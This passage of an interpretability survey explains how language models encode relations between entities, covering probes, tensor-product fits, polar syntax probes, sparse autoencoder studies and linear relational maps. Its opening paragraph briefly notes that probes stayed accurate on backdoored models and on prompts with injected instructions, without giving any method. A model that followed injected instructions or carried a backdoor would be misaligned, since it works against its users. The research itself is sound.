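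Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained the probes on text from simple templates, but the probes still worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The probes also stayed accurate in three situations where the model's answers did not: when the prompt contained an injected instruction, when the model had a backdoor, and when a gender stereotype conflicted with the text. In these cases, the model had apparently encoded the facts correctly but still answered incorrectly.

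This readout preserves relations, but the researcher has to supply the possible relations and their values in advance, as well as the order within each statement. For example, WorksAs takes a person and then an occupation, and the probes already identify which tokens are which. That would not be enough for a relation such as Phoned(Alice, Bob), because both are people, and similarity in the binding subspace could show that they belong together without showing who made the call.

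### A grid of entities and relations

A single tag per pair also becomes awkward when a text contains several facts about each person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts, including one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance. Berlin gets the label [2, 2] because it is linked to the second person (Jose) by the second relation ("lives in"), and Austin gets [2, 1].

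To find where a model might keep these numbers, Dai and colleagues used partial least squares, a form of regression. Let each row of a matrix $H$ be the activation at one place name, and let the same row of $Y$ contain its two numbers. After centring both, the method looks for unit vectors $w$ and $c$ that maximise

$$\operatorname{cov}(Hw,\, Yc)$$

It then removes what this direction explains and repeats the search. Principal component analysis instead picks the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not those directions relate to the labels.

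Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The activations formed a rough grid when plotted along the first two directions, with people along one axis and relations along the other. Dai and colleagues call each position a cell. The pattern persisted when some facts were missing or in a different order, so the numbers aren't just token counts.

The interventions used the question "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which gives the relation only by example. The model has to work out the second relation from Perm and the second person from Jose. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues moved the activation at "Berlin" to different points in the grid. The model favoured "Berlin" most when the activation was in its proper cell, and less as it moved away. In another, they shifted the activation at "Perm" within the question by one relation. The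 model then favoured the original answer less and the answer that matched the new relation more.

This second result is the stronger evidence, because the answer changed as the grid predicts. Dai and colleagues also showed that exaggerating an activation's coordinates in the grid reduced accuracy, while a similar change along random directions did little. But random directions are a weak control, since most of them have little effect on a model's output. The evidence that the grid has the same structure in different subject areas is weaker still. A grid fitted to one area often predicted the numbers poorly in another until Dai and colleagues shifted the activations, and their formula computes a separate shift for each cell, which guarantees that the average of every cell lines up.

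The grid comes closer to representing direction than a shared tag does. In "the dog bit the man", the activation at "man" would contain the numbers for the dog and for biting. In "the man bit the dog", the activation at "dog" would contain the numbers for the man and for biting. Applying the grid to these sentences is an extrapolation, because the texts paired people with places, jobs and the like. Dai and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when something changes from being the entity to being the attribute. The man switches between these roles in "The dog bit the man, and the man chased the cat."

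They repeated the test on gender stereotypes from the work on propositional probes. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, and the person living in Canada is female. The grid identified the right person in 95 per cent of cases that fitted the stereotype and 94 per cent of those that went against it. These figures are higher than the averages for propositional probes.

### Fitting a tensor product to a network

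Tags and grids describe how information is spread across tokens. McCoy and colleagues used their method, DISCOVER, to test whether single activations fit the tensor product formula $W(\sum_k f_k \otimes r_k) + b$.

1. Collect a network's activations for many inputs.
2. Choose a role scheme, which is a guess about the roles. "The spy helped the poet" might become spy as subject, helped as verb and poet as object.
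3. Start with arbitrary vectors for all the fillers and roles, and adjust them together with $W$ and $b$ until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activations, measured by squared error.
4. For new inputs, replace the network's activations with the formula's output and see whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

Giving every filler the same role turns the formula into a plain sum, so the method includes a test of the bag of concepts. A good fit is also informative because the formula is restrictive. With roles for subject, verb and object, it implies

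$$x(\text{spy helped poet}) - x(\text{spy helped baker}) + x(\text{captain helped baker}) = x(\text{captain helped poet})$$

A network that used an unrelated direction for each whole event would have no reason to obey this equation.

McCoy and colleagues first tried the method on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. They used four architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the networks produced entirely correct output from the substitute activations at least 97.3 per cent of the time on average, for every combination of task and architecture. The plain sum did badly on all these tasks. It succeeded only for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically. The original order is irrelevant to that task, so these networks apparently learned to encode the letters without their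 order.

### Tensor products in language models

McCoy and colleagues began with the activation at the full stop, the first position where it can depend on the whole sentence. They tested seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, on sentences such as "The captain helped the baker", in which any of 80 occupations could be the subject or the object. A separate transformer learned to reconstruct the sentence from this one activation, and did so perfectly for every model and layer tested. It did equally well when given the tensor product's output instead. One vector can therefore record which of two people came first, even when general knowledge doesn't suggest the order.

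But all these sentences were active, so the first person was always the agent, and a record of word order would have been enough to identify them. McCoy and colleagues also tried more varied sentences, including passives, and found that roles based on word position fitted the activations much better than roles based on grammar. They conclude that the activation at the full stop mainly encodes word order. Word order determines who did what to whom, but a reader has to use their knowledge of English to work it out.

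The transformer reconstructed the varied sentences better from the approximations than from the real activations it had trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, the proportion it got entirely right was 0.71 with the real activations and 0.96 with the approximations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's activations follow the tensor product pattern with some noise, and that the formula removes the noise.

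These experiments show what a newly trained reader can extract, so McCoy and colleagues also tested what the model itself uses. They gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar, including turning active sentences into passive ones. This time they replaced the activations at every layer for all the variable parts of the input. The best role scheme assumed that each token's activation describes the earlier tokens as well as the token itself, with roles specific to the task. When the replacements were built from this scheme, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

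They could also edit part of a structure by subtracting one filler-role product and adding another. For example, taking out "polite as object adjective" and putting in "polite as subject adjective" should turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists". These are some of the success rates:

| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
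| Move a letter to another list in a program | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 0.958 |

The average over all 31 kinds of edit was 0.903. Edits that respected a sentence's grammar worked much better than edits that respected only its word order, so the model uses more than word order in these tasks. McCoy and colleagues could usually change a filler by editing only the token concerned, but changing a role often failed unless they also edited the other tokens. This could help explain why Dawlah and colleagues had so little success changing roles, although their edits also differed in other ways.

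The formula could fit well even if the network had a separate, unrelated feature for each filler in each role. To check, McCoy and colleagues left certain combinations out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as the subject, and tested the formula on sentences that contained them. If the network stored each combination separately, the formula could not predict the missing ones. Given $n$ new combinations in one input, it could at best assign the leftover fillers to the leftover roles at random, which is right with probability $1/n!$, or one time in six for three. The formula did much better than this for all the networks except one transformer that interleaved letters and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic.

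This is probably the best available evidence that trained networks use the shared filler vectors on which the tensor-product reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn depends. But it is a result about representations, and other researchers have often found that networks misuse familiar words in unfamiliar positions. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop regular representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. The language model had already been trained on the combinations they left out when fitting their formula.

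DISCOVER also depends on the researcher's choice of roles, and a choice with more roles than the network uses can still fit perfectly. It cannot identify the exact kind of binding either. Plate's holographic representations and the other well-known binding schemes are special cases of the formula, so a network that used any of them would pass. All of them express an activation as a sum of role-specific directions. A feature-based decomposition of these activations is therefore possible in principle, if its features are role-specific directions.

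### Distance and angle between words

Probes for grammar illustrate how a method can lose direction even though the activations contain it. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning published the structural probe, which looks for a matrix $B$ such that the squared distance between two words' activations,

$$d(i, j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

equals the number of grammatical links between them. In "the cat chases the mouse", both nouns are one link from the verb and two links from each other. The same holds for "the mouse chases the cat". And because squaring removes the sign, the distance from $i$ to $j$ is always the distance from $j$ to $i$. The probe can show that two words are connected, but not how.

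Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, kept the distance and added the angle. Their polar probe looks for a matrix that makes all links of one type, such as verb to subject, point the same way, and makes different types perpendicular. Suppose that after this transformation the verb is at (0, 0), subjects are at (1, 0) and objects are at (0, 1):

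| Sentence | Cat | Mouse | Squared distances: cat–verb, mouse–verb, cat–mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat chases the mouse | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1, 2 |
| The mouse chases the cat | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1, 1, 2 |

The distances are identical, but the angles distinguish the sentences. To classify a new link, the probe computes its cosine with the average link of each type and picks the type with the largest absolute value. The sign of that cosine then shows which word is the head, the one the other depends on. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) builds this into the training objective by multiplying each link by +1 or −1 according to its direction.

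Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on English web text. They measured how well angles separate the types of link by calculating how often two links of the same type were more alike than two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95 per cent and the structural probe 74 per cent, where chance is 50. Raw activations scored 80 per cent, higher than the structural probe, perhaps because nouns and verbs already form separate clusters. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50 per cent, so the pattern comes from what the models learned.

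A harder test counts a link as correct only if the polar probe identifies the right two words, link type and direction. The probe got 62.9 per cent of links right in Llama-2-7b, 60.6 per cent in Mistral-7B and 70.2 per cent in BERT-large. BERT probably did better partly because it uses both earlier and later words, while the other two models can't use later words.

Grammatical links differ from roles. The doctor is the subject of both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", but is the agent only in the first. Identifying the roles would require combining the links with the form of the verb. The polar probe also only reads information from the activations, and Diego-Simón and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the angles it finds.

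### Where roles are hard to find

Denning and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Who Did What to Whom?*, compared the activations of four language models for pairs of sentences, some with the same agent and patient and others with the two reversed. People judge sentences to be similar in meaning when the roles match. The models' activations were similar when the sentences had similar grammar, and matching roles made little difference. Denning and colleagues also found little sign of roles in any subset of the hidden units, but some attention heads tracked roles reliably, whatever the grammar of the sentence.

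The results on similarity don't contradict the successful readouts. Consider a tensor product code in which the vectors for dog and man are perpendicular, all vectors have length one, and the agent and patient vectors have an inner product of $\rho$. The cosine similarity between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" is then

$$\frac{\langle d \otimes a + m \otimes p,\; m \otimes a + d \otimes p \rangle}{2} = \frac{\rho + \rho}{2} = \rho$$

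If $\rho$ is 0.95, the two sentences have almost the same representation, yet unbinding still recovers each filler exactly. Similarity measures how much of the activation depends on roles, and a model may need only a small part of the activation to encode them. A search through individual units could also miss a code like this, because the code spreads each role over many units and combines it with the words. The finding about attention heads fits the evidence from binding IDs, since in both cases part of the relation lies in the connection between tokens.

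One activation also seems to hold a limited amount of information. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes, and found that the activation at the final token did not contain the state of all the boxes. A five-word sentence, read at its full stop, is a much easier case. For longer texts, a method that reads only the last activation may miss relations that the model could still retrieve from earlier tokens.

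### CLIP and word order

The best-known claim that a network ignores word order is about CLIP, which turns a picture into one vector and a caption into another, and scores the match by their cosine similarity. In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (2022), Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether CLIP and similar models could tell a correct caption from one with the two things in a relation swapped, and most did poorly. Models could also do well on standard tests of matching pictures to captions even when the words were shuffled, so training for such matching does little to reward learning word order.

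Hsieh and colleagues criticize such benchmarks because many of the wrong captions are absurd. Absurd captions should make the test easier, so although they make high scores suspect, they don't explain CLIP's low score.

Later work located the loss more precisely. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), Koishigarina and colleagues trained probes on the picture vectors and the caption vectors separately, and found that each contained information about which attribute belonged to which object. The comparison between the two failed to use it. To see how this can happen, split each vector into a part $s$ for the concepts present and a part $b$ for their binding, and suppose that the concept parts are perpendicular to the binding parts. The score before normalisation is then

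$$\langle s_{\text{text}} + b_{\text{text}},\; s_{\text{image}} + b_{\text{image}} \rangle = \langle s_{\text{text}}, s_{\text{image}} \rangle + \langle b_{\text{text}}, b_{\text{image}} \rangle$$

If captions and pictures encode binding along unrelated directions, the last term is close to zero and only the concepts affect the match. Koishigarina and colleagues improved matching by applying a learned linear transformation to the caption vectors, which would have been impossible if the vectors were true bags of words. Their tests were about attributes, such as which of two objects is red, so they don't show that CLIP's vectors also encode who is chasing whom.

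## Do sparse autoencoders recover the relations a model uses?

Sparse autoencoders recover some of the parts from which a model builds a relation, but often not as one clean latent per part. Their training does not favour latents that match the roles in a sentence. Judging whether an SAE has found the right latents requires knowing how the model represents the relation, which is rarely possible in a large language model. Some researchers have therefore trained small transformers, worked out their mechanism, and checked how much of it an SAE recovers.

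### A model that looks up facts by address

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026), a workshop paper, studies a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each prompt lists five to eight facts like "Alice lives in Paris". Each fact consists of an entity, a relation and a second entity, followed by a comma. The prompt then gives the relation and first entity of one fact, in that order, and the model has to return the second entity. The order is reversed so that the model can't just continue a sequence it has already seen. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

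*Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of the project, sets out the circuit:

1. In the first layer, one attention head copies the first entity and the relation to the comma that ends the fact. The researchers call this pair the address.
2. The other head copies the second entity, which is the content, to the same comma.
3. At the question mark, the first layer puts together the address that the question asks for.
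4. In the second layer, attention compares this address with the one at each comma, finds the match and passes its content to the output.

Linear probes support this account. They recover the content with 100 per cent accuracy from one head's output and 0 per cent from the other's, while the second head's output yields the address with 100 per cent accuracy. To test whether the address controls the answer, the researchers copied the requested address onto the comma of a different fact. The model's output was then split between the two facts, as expected if both had the same address. When they also corrupted the right fact's address, the log-odds moved from about 24.5 in favour of the right answer to about 24.5 in favour of the other one.

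The model could have learned an unrelated vector for each of the 1,000 addresses. Instead, the average activation for an entity $e$ and a relation $r$ is very nearly a sum:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every address. This formula explains 99.8 per cent of the variance between addresses.

### Why this sum is unambiguous

A sum of concept vectors loses order, but an address has no order to lose. "Alice" is always the entity and "lives in" is always the relation, so anyone who knows which two items are present also knows the place of each. Two different addresses have the same sum only if

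$$u_e - u_{e'} = v_{r'} - v_r$$

that is, if exchanging one entity for another has the same effect as exchanging one relation for another. This can't happen if the entity vectors and relation vectors are all linearly independent. The problem returns when both items come from one vocabulary, such as the names of two people.

The whole fact can still be asymmetric, as in "Alice phoned Bob". The circuit could preserve who phoned whom by matrix binding, because separate heads, each with its own matrix, copy the two people to the comma. It also avoids the problem of two events, because each fact has its own comma and the model doesn't add the facts together.

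### What the autoencoder found

The researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight of them active at a time, on two sets of activations from the commas. One set was the address head's output, and the other was the residual stream after the first layer, which combines address and content. The SAEs explained at least 99.7 per cent of the variance, and the model still solved the task perfectly when their reconstructions replaced the original activations.

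The researchers tested whether single latents matched the parts of a fact by finding the best latent for each entity, relation or address and computing its F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of correct cases in which the latent is active. A perfect latent scores 1.

| Activations | What the latent should detect | Average F1 of the best latent |
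|---|---|---|
| Address head | First entity | 0.585 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 |
| Residual stream | Second entity (the content) | 0.958 |
| Residual stream | Whole address | 0.195 |

The 0.195 looks like the clearest failure, since a probe reads the whole address from the same activations with 100 per cent accuracy. But a perfect dictionary for this model would also score badly. An address is a sum of two vectors, so the natural dictionary has a latent for "Alice" and another for "lives in", and none for the pair. Suppose that the 1,000 addresses combine 100 entities with ten equally common relations. The "Alice" latent would be active for every fact about where Alice lives, which gives a recall of 1, but only a tenth of its activations would be for those facts. Its F1 would be

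$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 0.18$$

which is close to the measured value. A low score for the whole address is therefore what one should expect from an SAE that had correctly split the address into its parts.

The scores of 0.585 and 0.778 are better evidence of a shortfall, because the natural dictionary would score 1 on both. The SAE may have been too loosely constrained. It could use about eight latents for an address, although two are enough, and it had almost ten times as many latents as there are entities and relations. Under such loose constraints, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations almost perfectly, and training does not favor the one whose latents match the circuit.

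The write-up connects the result to what Wattenberg and Viégas call "dark matter", meaning features that an SAE misses, but doesn't claim it is a full example. The reconstructed activations still contain the information, since the model can use them. But the information is spread over several latents, so someone who reads their labels one at a time may not notice it.

### Order in the strength of a feature

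Another toy model shows how a decomposition can contain the order of two items although its list of active features doesn't. In *Order by Scale* (2025), a workshop paper about an attention-only transformer, the model encodes order by giving two vectors unequal weights. For example, it could represent "x then y" as $0.7x + 0.3y$ and "y then x" as $0.3x + 0.7y$. With $x$ = (1, 0) and $y$ = (0, 1), these are:

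| Order | Activation | Active features | Stronger feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| x then y | (0.7, 0.3) | x, y | x |
| y then x | (0.3, 0.7) | x, y | y |

Both activations have the same bag of features. Someone who keeps the strengths can recover the order by checking which feature is stronger, or just whether the strength of $x$ is above 0.5.

Attention can easily produce this code. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions. If the head puts 70 per cent of its attention on one token and 30 per cent on the other, the unequal weights encode their order without a separate direction for "first" or "second".

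This is matrix binding with two matrices that only rescale, $A = 0.7I$ and $B = 0.3I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The two orders differ by $0.4(x - y)$, which is zero only if $x = y$. But $Ax$ and $Bx$ point in the same direction, so an SAE has no duplicate "echo" feature to find. It can learn one latent per concept and still preserve the order, as long as the latent's strength is accurate.

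This code uses up the strength of a feature, which could otherwise represent how strongly a concept applies. It also works only if interference from other features stays well below the gap of 0.4. And it doesn't solve the problem of two events. If every agent has a weight of 0.7 and every patient 0.3, the sum still doesn't show which agent goes with which patient. *Order by Scale* demonstrates the mechanism only in a constrained toy setting and leaves the search for it in language models to future work.

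### Latents that work like dials

If a model encodes order in this way, an SAE trained on its activations might learn latents whose values carry information about order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), also a workshop paper, reports such latents in a toy model that has to copy two tokens in order. In one SAE, a latent's value correlated at 0.807 with the model's attention to the first token minus its attention to the second. For 98 per cent of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value, so the SAE had concentrated much of the information about order in a few latents.

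The researchers then scaled this latent up or down and ran the model on the result. The model swapped its outputs in 49.8 per cent of all cases, and in 77.8 per cent of cases when the latent was active. Scaling a latent whose value is zero has no effect, so the latent must have been active in about 64 per cent of cases. In the other cases, the model presumably relies on something else for the order.

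This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because it shows that the model's output depends on the latent's value. A researcher who checks only whether latents are active can miss such a difference in value. If a latent has the value 0.2 for one order and 0.9 for the other, it appears in the list of active latents both times, and a researcher comparing the lists would conclude that the SAE had lost the order. The finding shows that an SAE can learn a latent of this kind, but it comes from one latent in one SAE on a very simple task, so it doesn't show that SAEs for language models usually learn them.

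### One latent for each word in each role

Zhang and McCoy report the most favourable result for SAEs. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, and took one vector per sentence from each of six models. Three were language models and three were embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for comparing texts. The ideal dictionary for these sentences would have 159 latents: 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs.

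Zhang and McCoy built this dictionary from the word vectors, role vectors and matrix $W$ they got by fitting the tensor product formula to the activations, without training an SAE. To find the strength of "actor as subject", their encoder approximately undoes $W$, unbinds the subject role and takes the inner product of the result with the vector for "actor". These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single row of encoder weights. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder, the matrix that comes closest to undoing it.

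They compared the constructed SAEs with two kinds of trained SAE. One was an ordinary top-k SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents. The other was a supervised SAE, whose training also rewarded latents for matching the 159 word-role pairs. $R^2$ is the share of the variance that an SAE rebuilds. Quality is the probability that a latent is more active for a sentence that contains its word-role pair than for one that doesn't, so a useless latent would score 50 per cent. These are the averages over the six models:

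| SAE | Average $R^2$ | Average quality | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.98 | 88.7% | 72.5% |
| Supervised | 0.98 | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Constructed | 0.96 | 98.9% | 94.9% |

A dictionary of role-specific latents can therefore rebuild these activations almost as well as a dictionary learned without that constraint. Much of this accuracy seems to come from varying the strengths of the latents. The tensor product formula treats each word-role pair as either present or absent, and Zhang and McCoy report only that it explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in each language model. The SAEs they built from it, which can give each latent any strength, explained at least 98 per cent.

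A high quality score doesn't show that a latent distinguishes subject from object. A latent that is active whenever the actor appears, in either role, would still score about 99 per cent as a latent for "actor as subject". It would be wrongly active only when the actor is the object, which is the case in about one in 77 of the sentences without the actor as subject. The top-k SAEs' scores of 94 to 98 per cent on the language models therefore don't show that ordinary training found role-specific latents.

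Better evidence comes from the probes that Zhang and McCoy constructed from the same formula. Each probe has one row of weights per word, and by their equations the constructed SAE uses the same row for that word in that role. Naming the subject therefore amounts to finding the strongest of the 77 subject latents. The constructed probes did this about as accurately as trained probes, which were highly accurate for all the models. If the latents did not distinguish between roles, the two occupations in a sentence would be tied, and a probe could do no better than choose between them at random.

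### Roles and word positions

These sentences all have the same template, with the subject as the second word and the object as the last, so a latent that seems to represent "actor as subject" could instead represent "actor as second word". The SAEs preserve the order of the two people in either case, but only a latent for the agent would stay the same when "the actor will see the chef" becomes "the chef will be seen by the actor". The latents could plausibly represent position, since McCoy and colleagues found that activations at the full stop fitted roles based on word position better than roles based on grammar.

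Zhang and McCoy also ran a test that includes passive sentences. The model reads "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and has to supply the next word, "actor". The researchers replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about a linguist, and measured how far the answer moved towards "linguist". They then repeated this without running the second prompt, by calculating the change from the formula:

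$$W\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

The calculated and real replacements had almost identical effects across all layers and positions, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models. So the models use the difference between two fillers in the same role, and the formula predicts it well.

But the test goes only a little way towards separating role from position. The first sentence is always active, so its subject is always the second word. The model also doesn't need the roles to answer. The passive sentence has already mentioned the student, so the model could simply name the other person. And the two prompts differ only in who the subject is, so the intervention never exchanges the roles of two people. A stronger test would use both active and passive first sentences, and would add

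$$W\big((f_{\text{chef}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes (r_{\text{subject}} - r_{\text{object}})\big)$$

to the activation for "the actor will see the chef". If the model then answered questions as though the chef had seen the actor, whichever of them came first, the latents would represent roles and not just positions.

The SAEs in this comparison also had an easy task, because Zhang and McCoy trained them on sentences in which only the subject, verb and object vary. An SAE trained on general text has to divide its latents among far more kinds of content.

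### When an adjective changes the latents

For SAEs trained on ordinary language models, the adjective experiment by Bolik and colleagues shows how much the latents active at a noun depend on context. Its measure is the share of the noun's original latents that disappear when, for example, "a shovel" becomes "a yellow shovel":

$$\text{lost-latent rate} = \frac{\text{latents active without the adjectives but not with them}}{\text{latents active without the adjectives}}$$

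If latents combined like items in a bag, this rate would be zero. It was typically between 20 and 60 per cent. It rose with the number of adjectives, and often with the depth of the layer. The general pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and in several kinds of SAE. (A top-k SAE can't pass such a test even in principle, because its number of active latents is fixed and each new one displaces another.)

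Some of the lost latents were not lost entirely. In the middle layers of the main model, about 60 per cent of them had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun itself. At the layer where these latents disappeared, about 80 per cent of them had values close to zero just before the SAE applied its cut-off, so the adjective had removed what activated them rather than suppressing them. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference between overlapping directions can explain losses this large. They also considered whether a specific latent, such as one for yellow tools, had replaced a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce this effect lost latents in much the same way.

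Losing a latent can be correct, though. A latent for nouns that directly follow an article should be active on "shovel" in "a shovel" but not in "a yellow shovel". Latents that correctly encode grammatical relations would therefore fail a test of set-like behaviour. One could estimate how much of the loss comes from such latents by inserting a word that adds almost no meaning and counting how many latents disappear.

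The experiment doesn't test whether latents represent a relation's direction, because none of its phrases exchange two roles, but it gives a baseline for such a test. Just adding an adjective can remove 40 per cent of a noun's latents, so a researcher would have to find latents that change in the same way whenever the roles are exchanged, across many pairs of words. Bolik and colleagues also recorded only which latents were active, so their measure would miss an order encoded in the latents' strengths.

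### Do the effects of latents add up?

The set of latents changes with context, but the latents in a given activation may still have separate effects. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed different combinations of them and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They then tried to predict the effect of each combination $S$ of retained latents by adding up individual effects, and by also including an effect for each pair:

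$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} \theta_{ij}$$

Across 18 settings, each with one model and one behaviour, the individual effects of SAE latents were enough to rank new combinations of latents almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including pairwise effects raised this to 0.996. The effects of SAE latents were also closer to additive than those of randomly rotated directions that covered the same part of the activation. For subject-verb agreement in one model, individual effects left about 2 per cent of the variation unexplained for SAE latents and 12 per cent for rotated directions. Pairwise effects mattered more when the researchers combined latents to steer a model on a difficult test, where including them increased the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

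A large pair effect could indicate that the model uses two latents together, as it would if it had to match one entity with another. But it wouldn't give the direction of the relation, because $\theta_{ij}$ is defined for an unordered pair and is the same for "dog" with "man" as for "man" with "dog". The latents themselves would have to encode the direction, for example if one of them stood for "dog as agent".

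### The dictionary and the encoder

An SAE might also miss relations because its encoder computes the strengths of all the latents in a single pass. Older methods of sparse coding keep the dictionary fixed and solve a separate problem for each activation $y$:

$$\min_h \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Wh\|^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $W$ is the dictionary, $h$ holds the strengths of the latents, and the last term penalises the total size of those strengths. The method starts with every strength at zero and adjusts them repeatedly until a few latents rebuild the activation well. It is slower than a single pass, but it can account for overlaps between latents that a single pass gets wrong.

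*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on artificial activations with a known true dictionary. The training data left out certain combinations of concepts. For example, it might combine concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data combined concept 1 with concept 3. The task was to determine from the latents whether concept 1 was strongly present.

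Solving each activation separately with the true dictionary gave about 97 per cent accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. This shows that a sum of features can be enough to recover familiar concepts in new combinations. But with a dictionary learned by an SAE, the same slow method did little better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and a better encoder can't correct them. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that SAEs have weaknesses in both the encoder and the dictionary, but that the dictionary is what limits them.

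Features for roles could suffer in the same way. Suppose that in the training data dogs bite only men, and only dogs bite men. "Dog as agent" and "man as patient" are then always active together, so one latent along their sum can reconstruct both, which is sparser than using two. When a dog bites a cat, this latent responds at half its usual strength because only the dog's part matches, and the dictionary has no latent for "dog as agent" alone. Solving for the sparse code of each activation separately wouldn't help, because the dictionary would still contain the same latents.

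The older method of learning the dictionary worked better at small scale. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. In a test with 100 concepts, more training data greatly improved its dictionary but didn't make the SAEs as good. But with 5,000 or more concepts, the older method also learned poor directions, so it isn't yet a solution for language models.

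The evidence from real activations is weaker. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy, a linear probe 95.6 and a top-k SAE 94.6. These tasks didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, and the artificial data had no roles, so neither shows whether the method would recognise a familiar word in a new role.

### Form, training and reading

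A failure comes from the form of the decomposition if it would remain even with the true dictionary and exact strengths. Two failures meet this test: role-blind features with fixed strengths don't record the direction of a relation, and role-specific features don't record which entities belong to the same event when an activation is the sum of two events. The lack of a single latent for an entity-relation address also comes from the form, but it is harmless because a reader can combine the entity latent with the relation latent. Representing each entity-relation pair as one unit requires either a latent for every pair or a decomposition that includes products, such as a bilinear autoencoder.

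When a model's activations fit a sum of separate parts but the SAE doesn't find those parts, the likely cause is the SAE's training. The clearest example is the entities and relations in the toy circuit, because probes decode them perfectly and a dictionary with one latent for each would have fitted the activations. The learned directions in the artificial data are another example. Zhang and McCoy's constructed SAEs suggest that training could also do better on simple sentences, since a dictionary with a latent for each word in each role reconstructs the activations well.

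When the strengths of the latents contain the order but the researcher discards them, the fault lies in how the researcher reads the SAE. This failure can be fixed most easily, without a new model or SAE. The cause of the losses that Bolik and colleagues measured is less clear. They could come from poor dictionaries or from latents that correctly respond to grammar.

None of these studies tested an SAE trained on general text with a large set of role-swapped sentences and checked both which latents were active and how strongly. So far, the evidence that SAEs can represent the direction of a relation comes from toy models and fixed sentence templates.

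## How are causation, part-whole and ranking between concepts represented?

The experiments described so far put a relation into a prompt and looked for it in the activations. When a model instead learned the relation in training, for example that a wheel is part of a car, the activation at "wheel" may have no feature for being part of something. Researchers therefore study how the model gets from one concept to the other, or compare the two concepts' activations, to find which way the relation runs.

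### A relation as a map

In 2001 Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, in which each concept is a vector and each relation is a matrix that turns the first concept's vector into the second's. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in trained models, with an added offset:

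$$o \approx W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the activation at a subject, such as "Miles Davis", in an intermediate layer. The vector $o$ is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the object, "trumpet". The relation "plays the instrument" has its own $W_r$ and $b_r$.

The map determines the direction of the relation. It takes players as input and gives instruments as output, so neither concept needs a feature for being the player or the instrument. Whether a relation can hold both ways also depends on the map. Suppose that subjects and objects share one space and the map only adds a fixed vector $b$ to the subject $s$ to give the object $o$. If $o = s + b$ and $s = o + b$, then $2b = 0$, so any nonzero offset gives an asymmetric relation. A matrix that swaps the two numbers in a vector turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and back, which suits a symmetric relation such as "is married to".

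Hernandez and colleagues derived their maps from the model's Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change that the J-lens also uses, rather than training them. They averaged the Jacobian over eight examples of a relation and multiplied the result by a constant, because the average underestimated how far the output moves. They then tested whether the map predicts the same first token as the whole model when given a new subject.

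In GPT-J, the linear map's output matched the model's more than 60 per cent of the time for almost half of 47 relations. Adding a fixed vector to the subject's representation matched less often, so "Miles Davis plus instrument" is too simple a description. Some relations had no good linear map. For a company's chief executive, no linear method matched GPT-J's output more than 6 per cent of the time, although GPT-J's own answers were correct for 69 chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many names of people and companies for a model to encode them linearly at one layer.

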